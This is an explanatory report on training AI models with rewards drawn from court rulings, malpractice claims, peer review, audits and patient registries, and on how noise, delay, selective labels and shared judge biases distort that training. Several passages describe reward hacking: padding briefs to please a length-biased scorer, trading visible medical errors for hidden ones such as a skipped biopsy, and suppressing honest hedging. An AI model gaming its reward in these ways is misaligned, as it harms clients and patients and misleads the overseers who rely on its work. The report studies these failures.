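# Court Rulings, Malpractice Claims, Peer Review, Audits and Patient Outcomes as Rewards for Training AI

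## Why look to courts, auditors and hospitals for a training signal?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by trial and error. The model produces an output, some process gives it a numerical score called the reward signal, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often calculate this score quickly by comparing an answer with an answer key or by running the code, but much of what lawyers, doctors and accountants produce has no answer key.

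Law, medicine, auditing and research have institutions that judge work after the fact. Appeals courts reverse trial judges, insurers pay malpractice claims, regulators inspect audits, researchers review each other's papers, and hospitals record which patients died. This report calls all of these adjudication systems, and calls whatever they record about a piece of work its verdict. The proposal is to use these verdicts as rewards for training AI. Its success would depend partly on how closely verdicts follow true quality, meaning whether the work was in fact good, and partly on how verdicts could get into the training process. Statisticians measure how closely verdicts follow true quality with the Youden index, among other tools.

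### How a reward changes a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with some randomness, so the same prompt yields different answers on different tries. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used training method that exploits this. It samples a group of answers to one prompt, gives each a reward, and computes an advantage for each:

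advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then makes the tokens of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a model is asked, "What is the remainder when 7 to the power 100 is divided by 13?" and its four sampled answers end in 9, 3, 11 and 1. The correct remainder is 9. A program compares each answer with the key and gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, so nobody has to read the reasoning. Subtracting the mean reward of 0.25 and dividing by the standard deviation of about 0.43 gives the right answer an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

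GRPO compares answers only with each other, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer earns the same reward. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability of this happening with a pass/fail reward. If the model succeeds with probability p and the group has G answers, it is p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a prompt that the model gets right one time in ten, the model learns nothing from 43% of groups of eight answers. Many institutional verdicts are just as coarse, such as whether a ruling was reversed or affirmed, or whether a claim was paid.

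Suppose a client asks whether a supplier's three-week delay lets it cancel a contract, and a model writes four legal memos in response. The first advises cancelling. The second also advises cancelling but warns that the client's friendly emails after the deadline may have waived the right. The third says the delay is too minor, and the fourth says the answer depends on a clause that nobody has sent the lawyer. Two good lawyers could rank these memos differently, and both would first have to read the contract and look up the cited cases. A judge might eventually rule on the dispute, but the parties may well settle first. This kind of task is unverifiable, meaning that nobody can easily and reliably check the result at training time.

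The lack of a reference answer, rather than the subject, makes professional work hard to grade automatically. In *Expanding RL with Verifiable Rewards Across Diverse Domains*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on college-level exam questions, with law, medicine and economics among the most common subjects. Each question came with an answer by a domain expert. Simple matching rules could easily check only 45.4% of these reference answers, compared with 60.3% in a set of school mathematics questions. But a language model that could see the expert's answer graded responses adequately, and two different grader models agreed almost perfectly. Legal memos can't be graded this way because, unlike legal exam questions, they don't come with answer keys.

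### What developers use instead

Developers already train models on unverifiable tasks, sometimes by grading answers against a rubric, a list of criteria for a particular task. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) built rubrics for about 20,000 medical prompts, with an average of 7.5 criteria each. One prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. Its rubric gives heavy weight to using the right formula, which yields 780 milliequivalents, and equal weight to recommending only about 150 at first. It gives somewhat less weight to explaining why a partial correction is safer. A second language model grades each answer, either by marking each criterion as met or unmet, with the weighted share met as the reward, or by considering the whole rubric and giving one overall score. The overall score worked better.

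The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt and trained a small open model with GRPO. They tested it on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with grading criteria by physicians. It scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model whose reward was a judge's bare rating from 1 to 10. A further experiment, with training prompts from HealthBench itself, separates the ingredients:

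| Source of the reward | Score on held-out HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|
| Bare rating by a model | 23.9% |
| Rating by a model that sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The machine-written rubrics cost little and worked no worse than the physicians' own, provided that the model writing them was given a good reference answer. The judgment of what makes a response good comes from that reference answer and from the model doing the scoring. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers both in training and in the HealthBench test, so some of the gain may reflect a better fit to that model's scoring. That probably doesn't explain the whole gain, since training with science rubrics also improved results on multiple-choice science questions. However, no patients were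 treated in either the training or the test.

Training can rely on even less human labeling. Bansal and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard had experts grade about 100 examples of rewritten search queries and explain their grades, then turned the explanations into a rubric for a model to apply. Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Compute as Teacher*, use no human labels, so any medical judgment in the process was already in the models. The original version of their model merges the sampled answers into a single answer and writes yes-or-no criteria from it. A separate judge model then scores each sample by the share of criteria it meets. Scores on HealthBench improved until the sampled answers became alike, which left GRPO little to compare.

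Buying expert labels is the more expensive option. Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (June 2026) describes how researchers at the hedge fund Bridgewater trained a model to filter documents, for example by whether a news article matters to a senior investor. They started with labels from non-expert contractors, many of which were wrong. To save their experts' time, they trained a model on these labels, had it label the same examples again, and sent the experts only the cases where the two labels disagreed. This check would miss any error the model had learned to repeat. The final model agreed with the investors 84.7% of the time, against 78.2% for the best commercial model they tried, and cost about a fourteenth as much to run. But it learned the judgment of Bridgewater's own staff, so an article counts as relevant if an investor says it is, whether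 or not reading it ever improved a trade.

The remaining substitute is a reward model, which learns from past judgments to score new outputs in the judges' place. Su and colleagues trained one on 160,000 verdicts by a much larger language model, and they mention an earlier one, for mathematics alone, that took about 800,000 examples. Most of the work comes at the start, and scoring takes little after that. But a reward model can learn the wrong patterns from its examples. Gunjal and colleagues warn that those trained on human preferences tend to overfit to length, formatting and the labellers' quirks.

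### The case for consequences, and a reply

In all these methods, a person or model judges an answer before anybody has acted on it. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) call this "human prejudgement" and think it limits how good a model can become. An expert who scores a treatment plan on paper can reward only the merits she recognizes, so a model trained on her scores can't learn to find plans that are better than she realizes. Silver and Sutton want "grounded" rewards, which come from what happens after the model acts, such as resting heart rate for a health assistant, exam results for a language tutor, or profits, error rates and crop yields in other fields. People can still provide these rewards. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, and Silver and Sutton think this should be a better guide than an expert's opinion of the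 recipe.

Optimizing hard for a single measure can produce results nobody wanted. Silver and Sutton propose letting users' feedback adjust which signals count and how much, so that a bad reward gets corrected along the way. They offer this as a sketch and say there is no guarantee of perfect alignment.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He names five properties that help: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the check is accurate, and it measures degrees of quality rather than only pass or fail. Institutional verdicts do badly on most of these, and Wei's own example of a task that is slow to verify, a novel diet, is a medical one. But he also points out that work done in advance, such as preparing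 an answer key or a set of software tests, can make a task easier to verify. The archives of courts and hospitals look attractive because judges, inspectors and nurses have already done this work over decades, and others have paid for it.

Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay of June 2026, replies that a task must have a checkable result and also be "grindable", meaning that thousands of copies of a model can attempt it in parallel from an identical starting point. It is easy to check whether an online order went through, but he says AI has been slower to learn to operate websites than to write code, partly because a developer can copy a code repository a thousand times, while Amazon will block a thousand bots at its checkout. Replicas of the websites may solve that problem. He sees no such fix for winning a court case or having a profitable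 day in the markets, where the result may take months or years and nobody can replay events with one move changed to find out which move mattered. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that drug trials take time however well they are designed, but count the delay as a possible safety benefit, because it would slow an AI's improvement of itself.

### The five systems

In an appeals court, a panel of judges reviews a lower court's decision, but only if a party, normally one that lost, appeals. The record shows whether the panel affirmed or reversed the decision, usually with written reasons.

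A malpractice claim begins when a patient or family member alleges that negligent care caused harm. Lawyers and insurers settle most claims, and a judge or jury decides some of the rest. The record shows whether anyone paid, and how much.

Peer review starts with a submission to a journal, conference or funder. An editor or organiser sends it to a few researchers in the field, who write reports and often give scores, and the submission is then accepted or rejected.

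In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board selects some of accounting firms' audits of listed companies, reviews the working papers and lists the deficiencies it finds. Separately, the Securities and Exchange Commission can bring enforcement actions over false accounts.

A clinical outcome registry records what happened to patients, and nobody rules on each case. Hospital staff enter every patient who has a particular heart operation, for example, along with how ill the patient was beforehand and whether the patient died or had complications. Statisticians then compare hospitals' results, adjusting for how ill the patients were.

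In Silver and Sutton's terms, this group includes both grounded signals and human prejudgments. A patient's survival is clearly grounded. A peer review is a prejudgment of a manuscript, much like a rubric score, but it takes longer to produce. An appellate ruling has elements of both, because it is an expert's opinion of a document and also the outcome the client was paying a lawyer to bring about.

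### One verdict, sixteen answers

GRPO needs a reward for every answer in the group. Suppose a developer gives the model the case file from a 2015 appeal and samples 16 briefs. The archive shows that the human lawyer's brief lost, but not what the court would have done with any of the new ones. The old ruling therefore can't score them the way an answer key scores answers to a mathematics problem. There are three ways round this, and each trains the model to do something different.

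The simplest approach is to have the model predict the verdict. The model reads the file and estimates the probability that the court reversed, and a program checks the forecast against the record. The program can reward all 16 samples at once, as often as the developer likes, so this is ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A similar approach already works for forecasting world events. In Thinking Machines' *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026), the forecasting company Mantic reports an agent about as accurate as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a medium setting, at a fifteenth of the cost per forecast.

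But predicting a verdict is a different skill from doing work that deserves a good one. If a court affirms nine decisions in ten, a model that always answers "affirmed" is right 90% of the time without reading any of the cases. A better forecaster might notice which judges are on the panel or whether the appellant could afford a lawyer. Those facts improve the forecast, but writing a better brief wouldn't change them. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the court was right. A model gets the same reward for correctly predicting that a sound argument will lose as for correctly predicting that it will win. Forecasts are useful to clients who want to know their chances, but this training doesn't push the model to write better arguments.

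A developer who wants better briefs can instead train a reward model on past briefs and their verdicts, or draw up a rubric from the courts' written reasons, and use either to score the 16 new ones. Every answer gets a reward within seconds, and the model practises the actual work. But the scorer has learned what correlated with winning, which may not be what caused it. If rich clients win more often and their lawyers write longer briefs, the scorer will favour length, and the model will learn to write longer briefs. This is called reward hacking, because the reward rises without the work getting better. No court ever sees these briefs, so no ruling can correct the scorer's mistake.

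The last way is to put the model to work and wait for verdicts. This is the only way to get verdicts on what the model itself wrote, and it is closest to what Silver and Sutton have in mind. Patel expects AI to eventually learn mostly on the job, though he stresses how much data today's methods need. His example of a system that already learns in use is the code editor Cursor, whose autocomplete handles more than 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggested edits programmers accept. Courts and audit inspectors judge far less work than that. And since a client can file only one of the 16 briefs, the other 15 never get a verdict. GRPO then has no group to average over, so the developer has to compare the brief with briefs from other cases, which had different facts and judges.

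## How much delay and random error can training absorb?

An institution can misjudge work in two ways. It can approve bad work, as when an inspector passes an audit that missed a fraud, or it can condemn good work, as when an insurer pays a claim over careful treatment. The false-positive rate, FP, is the share of bad work that gets a good verdict. The false-negative rate, FN, is the share of good work that gets a bad one. The Youden index combines them:

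J = 1 − FP − FN

J is 1 if the verdicts are always right, 0 if they have nothing to do with quality, and negative if they favour bad work. J can differ a lot from accuracy. Suppose 95 audits in 100 are sound, and an inspector passes all 100. The inspector is right 95% of the time, but FP is 1 and FN is 0, so J is 0 and a model could learn nothing from these verdicts.

### Why errors shrink the signal by a factor of J

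Suppose a favorable verdict gives a reward of 1 and an unfavorable one gives 0. A good answer then earns 1 − FN on average, because the institution wrongly rejects it with probability FN. A bad answer earns FP on average. The difference, (1 − FN) − FP, is J. If a court has an FP of 0.4 and an FN of 0.3, good briefs earn 0.7 on average and bad ones earn 0.4. The difference is 0.3, compared with 1 for a perfect court.

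GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so only this gap matters, and then divides by the standard deviation, σ. The average advantage of a good answer over a bad one is therefore J/σ. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this does over many updates. If p is the model's probability of giving a bad answer, p changes at a rate proportional to

−(J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Every term except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction of training. If J is above 0, bad answers gradually disappear. If J is 0, the model drifts without improving. If J is below 0, good answers disappear. In this mathematical model, noise that leaves J above 0 changes how fast training works (the "rate") but not where it ends up (the "fate").

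Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps. That estimate fits a task the model gets right half the time. If the model gets a task right one time in ten and both error rates are 25%, their formula implies that training runs at about a third of its error-free speed, because undeserved rewards for the many bad answers increase σ. If the model never produces a good answer, training has nothing to reinforce, however accurate the verdicts are.

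They tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. They ran each program against unit tests, randomly changed some of the results, and used GRPO with eight programs per problem. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of held-out problems on the first try. These are the averages of five runs after 1,410 training steps:

| J | Bad programs accepted | Good programs rejected | Problems solved |
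|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicted, and rewards only slightly worse than a coin toss destroyed almost all of the model's ability. The claim that noisy runs eventually catch up with the clean one is less secure, because they were all still behind when training stopped. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) also point out that developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Training then settles where the reward and the penalty balance, so with a weaker signal it settles at a lower level, however long it runs.

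The two rows with a J of 0.3 suggest that accepting bad work does more harm than rejecting good work, though their results differ by only 1.4 points. When the checker's only mistake was rejecting some good programs, every program it rewarded was correct. When its only mistake was accepting some bad ones, about five in six of the programs it rewarded at the start of training were wrong, because the model was then getting most problems wrong.

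### How much noise models have tolerated

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) report the best-known result in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems with PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO. They reversed the reward for a random share of the questions, so that wrong answers earned 1 and right answers earned 0. With 40% of questions reversed, J is only 0.2, but the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%. The score with correct rewards was 75.85%. Training failed when 50% of questions were reversed, which makes J 0.

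Another experiment in the same paper suggests an explanation that is less encouraging for anyone hoping to use unreliable institutions as a source of rewards. Lv and colleagues stopped checking answers and instead rewarded the model for using 40 common reasoning phrases, such as "first, I need to". The score peaked at 70.21%, before the model's reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space to answer. They conclude that the model had already learned to do the mathematics, and that this training mostly drew the ability out. If so, the 72% isn't evidence that a model can learn something new from rewards that are wrong 40% of the time.

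Qwen models' scores on this test may also be inflated. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a sibling of the model above, the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It correctly completed 54.6% of the problems, which suggests that it had seen many of them before. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%.

Llama also tolerated much less noise. According to Gupta and Joshi, it collapsed in Lv and colleagues' experiments when 30% of questions had reversed rewards, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicted only slower learning. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) likewise found that models coped with noisy and even random rewards mainly on kinds of task they already handled well. A strong model that already writes competent briefs might therefore tolerate many bad rulings, but the training would probably be making it more consistent at what it could already do. A developer who wants it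 to learn things it can learn only from the rulings needs more accurate rulings than these results suggest.

Losses were much larger in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), where error rates of 10% and 20% cut Qwen3-1.7B's score on a maths benchmark from 48.93% to 39.70%, and rates of 30% and 40% cut it to 34.24%. Gupta and Joshi think this was partly because the training set-up lacked the usual limit on the size of each update. Restoring the limit in a short test recovered about 6 points.

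### One wrong verdict or sixteen

The pattern of errors also matters. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on simple Python problems. The model wrote 16 programs per problem, and each was scored on the share of unit tests it passed. When the results for a whole group of programs were reversed at once, the average score late in training stayed within a point of the noise-free score of 89.0 for noise rates up to 20%, and was 2 points lower at 30%. At 40%, the best score was about 8 points lower. The test set had only 90 problems, and the confidence interval at 20% noise ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

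At the same error rate, errors in individual results did more harm than errors that reversed whole groups. With 10% noise, reversing single programs or single test results lowered two models' best scores by 3.0 to 4.6 points, while reversing whole groups lowered them by less than a point. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs, but the arithmetic of GRPO supports them. Reversing 10% of groups leaves the other 90% free of errors, whereas giving 10% of individual programs the wrong reward puts at least one error in about four out of five groups of 16. If all 16 programs in a group are correct, the group should not change the model. But if one of them gets a 0 by mistake, its advantage is about −3.9, which pushes the model strongly away from a good answer. Reversing the whole group would give all 16 programs a 0 and still leave the model unchanged.

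Lv and colleagues expected errors in individual answers to do little harm, perhaps because they used PPO without standardising rewards within a group. With institutional verdicts, the kind of error depends on how the developer uses them. If a developer turns an old ruling into an answer key and the ruling was wrong, every answer in the group will be misgraded together. A reward model that scores each brief separately can misgrade some answers and not others, which is more damaging.

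Archived rulings pose a further problem because a wrong ruling stays wrong each time the model trains on the case, while Plesner and colleagues drew new errors on every pass. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested fixed errors by replacing some correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models improved on new problems even when almost every label was wrong. Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new problems, which suggests they had learned the wrong answers.

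Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately, trying all 25 combinations of five rates from 5% to 50%. The best score was 89.2 with both rates at 5% and 78.1 with both at 50%. The researchers warn that this design can't show whether false positives or false negatives are worse. For each group of programs, two random draws decided whether each kind of error occurred. The rewards were correct if neither error occurred and reversed if both did. If only one occurred, every program in the group got the same reward and the model learned nothing, whichever error it was. Swapping the two rates therefore changes the results only by chance. The score was 86.0 with false negatives at 50% and false positives at 15%, and 88.6 with the rates swapped, so single runs can differ by a few points by chance.

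The model scored 78.1 even with J at 0, up from 48.7 before training. It could still learn from the one part of the reward that the researchers had left uncorrupted, a penalty for answers that contained no properly marked code.

There is little evidence from outside mathematics and programming. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on open-ended requests for help, using reward models that agreed with human preferences 85%, 75% or 65% of the time. GPT-4o and human judges saw little difference between the models trained at 85% and 75%, but the one trained at 65% was clearly worse. An accuracy of 65% on evenly balanced labels corresponds to a J of about 0.3, so the harm appeared at a higher J than in mathematics. The 65% reward model also gave most answers similar scores, so the experiment can't show how much of the harm came from its errors.

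Nearly all of this research concerns random errors in mathematics or code, and 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model. But the errors of courts and hospitals follow patterns, and an error that a model can learn to trigger does far more damage than a random one at the same rate.

### Too few verdicts, too late

A developer can make up for noise in unit tests by running more of them, but can't order more court rulings. If an AI system started writing 10,000 tax opinions a year in January 2027, and two per cent of them led to a court ruling five years later, the first rulings would come in January 2032, followed by about 200 a year.

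Suppose the developer wants to compare two ways of drafting, one that gives a sound opinion 80% of the time and one that does so 70% of the time. If the rulings were always right, a standard statistical test would need about 290 rulings for each method, or about three years' worth, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If both error rates are 35%, J is 0.3, and the courts will uphold 59% of the opinions written the first way and 56% of those written the second. The test would then need about 4,300 rulings for each method, or 43 years' worth. A programmer could overcome the same level of noise with a larger computing budget, but the tax adviser would have almost nothing to learn from.

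The system also repeats its mistakes during the wait. If it misreads one tax rule in 5% of its opinions, it will have made that mistake 2,500 times before the first ruling. Even if the developer corrects it that day, rulings on the old opinions will keep arriving until the end of 2036, and the first ruling on a corrected opinion won't come until 2037. A tax lawyer who spots the misreading in 2027 can fix it without waiting for a judge, so the delay matters most for mistakes that nobody notices, which are also the ones a developer most needs the courts to catch.

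### Which step earned the result?

By the time a court rules on a tax opinion, the client has filed a return, answered the tax authority's questions and perhaps turned down a settlement. The ruling is a single verdict on the opinion and all of these steps. Even within the opinion, GRPO gives every token the same advantage, so if the client loses, training discourages the correct reading of one statute along with the misreading of another. Over many rulings, training separates the two because the correct reading also appears in opinions that win.

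AI researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) studied it in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, using a simulated produce wholesaler where a model does the buying for 90 days. If the model delivers too little to a restaurant, the restaurant orders less over the following weeks. The model can prevent this by covering shortfalls with expensive local purchases. Of 16 leading models, only three earned more on average than a simple fixed buying rule, which made $6,412 a quarter.

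A model often worked out what was wrong but didn't act on it. The researchers examined 323 simulated quarters in which customers reacted to short deliveries. The model wrote that its own shortfalls had caused the falling orders in 21.4% of these quarters. It both wrote this and protected all six customers within three mornings in only 3.7% of the 323 quarters. So even a model that correctly attributes a delayed result may need further training to change what it does.

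The researchers then trained an open model, Qwen3.8-27B. They restored the simulator to a morning between day 60 and day 85 of an earlier run and had the model continue from there four times. Each attempt earned a reward of 1 if it finished the quarter with a higher profit than the earlier run, and 0 otherwise. Since all four attempts had the same history and faced the same future events, any difference in profit between them came from what the model did after that morning. Starting this late in the quarter also meant that each reward had to be attributed to at most 30 days of decisions.

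On a business it hadn't seen, the trained model withdrew customers' protection 1.0 times per quarter, compared with 5.8 for the untrained model with the same instructions. It lost more than $10,000 in one of 12 quarters, compared with three for the untrained model. Its average profit was $1,489 higher, but the standard error was $1,133, so the difference could be chance. It still lost an average of $4,495 a quarter. The trained model also kept too little stock, and because it protected customers more reliably, it spent heavily on emergency purchases to keep its promises.

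The method requires returning to the same starting point and trying something else, which Patel says nobody can do with a court case.

### Learning from cases that are already over

A developer can avoid the wait by training on old cases and hiding the outcomes from the model. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) did this with news events. The researchers generated yes-or-no questions about what would happen after a certain date and trained Qwen3-32B to estimate probabilities using only articles from before that date. A second model, with access to later news but not to the forecasts, determined what had happened, and the researchers discarded questions it couldn't settle confidently. Every event was settled after Qwen's original training data ended, so the model couldn't have remembered the result.

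The reward was the log score. If the model gives an event probability p, its reward is log(p) if the event happens and log(1 − p) if it doesn't. An 80% forecast therefore earns −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it doesn't. The score penalises false confidence heavily, so a 99% forecast earns −4.61 if the event doesn't happen. A forecaster maximises its expected score by giving the probability it believes.

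For each of 5,120 training questions, the model made four forecasts, and GRPO compared each forecast's reward with the average of the four. Because all four were about the same event, an unlikely outcome gives the most sensible forecast the worst reward, much as when Plesner and colleagues reversed the rewards for a whole group. Over many questions, these surprises average out.

Turtel and colleagues tested the trained model on 293 questions written by people for the forecasting site Metaculus. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Training improved the model's score from 0.247 to 0.179, better than the 0.211 scored by a Qwen model with seven times as many parameters. Training also roughly halved the gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it was right.

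This is good evidence that a model can learn from real outcomes without anyone waiting for them during training. But the events were settled within days or weeks, and the researchers could generate thousands of questions from the news, while a court issues a limited number of rulings. The events must also have ended after the period covered by the model's original training data, which rules out most of a court's archive unless the developer starts from an older model or removes the cases from that data.

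Training on old cases doesn't solve the problem of outdated verdicts either. In the tax example, if 8% of the rules change each year, about a third will have changed between an opinion and its ruling. The ruling might then penalise advice that was wrong in 2027 but is right in 2032. A developer who hides the ending of a 2027 case gets the reward at once, but it still rewards applying the rules of 2027. The same problem arises in medicine when a new drug replaces the treatment doctors were using when the patients entered the registry. Turtel and colleagues barely faced this problem, because their training forecasts ended on 30 January 2025 and their test forecasts began on 1 February.

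## What does a model learn when verdicts are selective, biased or open to influence?

Collecting more verdicts averages out random errors, but it makes a model learn systematic errors more thoroughly. Systematic errors arise when whole kinds of case never reach a judge, when all the judges share a prejudice, or when the model can provoke a mistake in its favour.

### Cases that nobody judged

In an American bail hearing, a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, partly by predicting whether the defendant would commit a crime if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, asked whether an algorithm could improve on these decisions. The comparison is hard because the data include crimes committed by defendants the judges released, but can't show what the jailed defendants would have done.

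Released defendants may also differ from jailed ones in ways that nobody recorded. Suppose two 19-year-olds face the same charge and have the same criminal record. One comes to court with his parents and his employer, and the judge releases him. The other comes alone, and the judge jails him. An algorithm that learns only from released defendants will predict that 19-year-olds with this record are safe to release. But its data include only those with family support, and adding more hearings wouldn't correct that.

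When only some cases get a verdict, researchers call this the selective labels problem. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists fields where it occurs, including medical testing and financial auditing. It also affects appeals and malpractice claims, because nobody judges the work unless someone complains. A developer can either count the cases without complaints as successes or leave them out.

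Suppose a model writes 1,000 treatment plans, of which 100 are negligent, and the developer counts silence as success. Patients complain about 10% of the negligent plans and 1% of the others. Training then rewards 90 of the 100 negligent plans, and J is only 0.09. This would mainly slow learning if the complaints came at random, but patients complain about harm they can see. An overdose that makes a patient collapse the same evening brings a complaint, while a missed tumour may go unnoticed for years. The model therefore learns to avoid noticeable mistakes, and training rewards it for replacing them with unnoticeable ones where it can, such as skipping a needed biopsy because it might cause bleeding.

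Training only on cases that received a verdict can produce a model that is worse than guessing, as Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer found in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). They studied emergency patients who had an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors examined some of these patients' heart arteries with a catheter, the only test that could show whether an artery needed treatment. The researchers trained three models to predict from the ECG which of the catheterised patients would need a stent or bypass. They measured performance with the AUC (0.5 for guessing), the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't.

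Among catheterised patients, the models' AUCs were 0.740 to 0.770. Among patients who had neither a catheter examination nor a stress test, the scores' AUCs for predicting a major cardiac event within 30 days were 0.381 to 0.478. In this group, patients with higher risk scores tended to have fewer events.

The probable cause is the way doctors choose whom to test. They catheterise a patient with a normal ECG only if something else worries them, such as the symptoms or a blood test. Suppose 10% of patients with normal ECGs have a disease that the ECG can't detect, and doctors test 90% of these but only 5% of the rest. By Bayes' rule,

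odds of disease among the tested = odds among all × (0.90 ÷ 0.05)

This multiplies the odds by 18, so about 67% of the tested patients with normal ECGs have the disease, compared with about 1% of the untested ones. A model that sees only tested patients will learn that a normal ECG is a sign of disease.

Schubert and colleagues' other results support this explanation. A model trained to detect unstable angina, which often leaves the ECG normal, had an AUC of 0.310 among the untested patients. Models trained on three types of heart attack had AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709 on the same patients. The change in outcome from needing a stent to having a cardiac event might account for some of the original drop, but it can't explain this contrast. Counting the untested patients as healthy wouldn't have worked either, because 12.7% of their visits were followed by a major cardiac event, though not all of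 those events reflected missed disease.

These ECG models only predicted diagnoses, but a reward model does a similar job when it predicts a court's verdict from a brief. Suppose that parties with weak-looking cases appeal only when their lawyers know something that isn't in the papers, for example that the trial judge openly ignored a witness. A reward model trained on appeals could then learn to treat a weak-looking case as a sign that the party will win. Testing it on other appeals wouldn't reveal the problem, just as the ECG models looked sound when tested on catheterised patients. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the general difficulty that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decisions it is supposed to improve.

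Statistical corrections need information that an archive may lack. In simulations by Schubert and colleagues, reweighting patients by their ECGs alone didn't prevent the reversal. Reweighting by the true probability of being tested did prevent it, but this method used the facts that the model couldn't see. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections often fail even when the records contain everything the decision-maker knew.

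### Reliable failures and doubtful passes

A program that fails a valid unit test has a bug, but a program that passes may have bugs that nobody tested for. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, call a signal one-sided if its failures are trustworthy and its passes are not. They use two measures, the share of failures that are real and the share of passes that are wrong. For the small model Qwen3-4B, before any training, they found:

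| Task and check | Failures that are real | Passes that are wrong | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests programs, public tests | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| TACO programs, public tests | 100% | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| Logic puzzles, rule checks | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| Olympiad maths, the model checks its own answers | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

The tests caught nearly the same share of wrong programs on CodeContests and TACO. But most of the TACO programs that passed were wrong, because the model got far more of those problems wrong. The chance that passing work is correct therefore depends on how good the work was before inspection, as well as on how well the inspection catches errors.

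The same is true of failures. In the treatment example, 10 patients with negligent plans complain and so do 9 with sound plans, so only 53% of the complaints are justified. Patients with sound plans rarely complain, but there are nine times as many of them as patients with negligent plans. A developer who trusts complaints and ignores silence would wrongly treat this as a one-sided signal. Training only on failures makes sense only after somebody has measured how many of them are real.

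### A preference that every judge shares

Suppose 100 reviewers score a manuscript. Each score is off by about one point at random, and each reviewer also adds half a point because the author works at a famous university. Averaging the scores reduces the random error to about 0.1 points but does not reduce the half-point bias.

A reward model picks up such preferences from its training data, which often consists of pairs of answers and a judge's choice between them. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is

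1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If judges pick the more confident of two equally good legal memos 62% of the time, the reward model learns to give confidence an extra 0.5. More comparisons make that estimate more precise.

Training then amplifies the preference. It usually includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model. Once training settles, a reward bonus of b for some feature has multiplied the odds of that feature by e^(b/β). With a bonus of 0.5 and a β of 0.1, the odds rise 148-fold. If half of the original model's memos sounded confident, more than 99% of the trained model's memos will, although the judges preferred confidence only 62% of the time. If the judges had made random mistakes instead, neither kind of memo would have become more common.

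*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found consistent preferences of this kind in all five reward models it examined, including the top model in a standard ranking. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers reduced the reward models' accuracy at picking them by 22.6% on average. All five also preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same wrong answer with a hedge. A model trained on such rewards would learn to hide doubt, which an honest answer in law or medicine often has to include.

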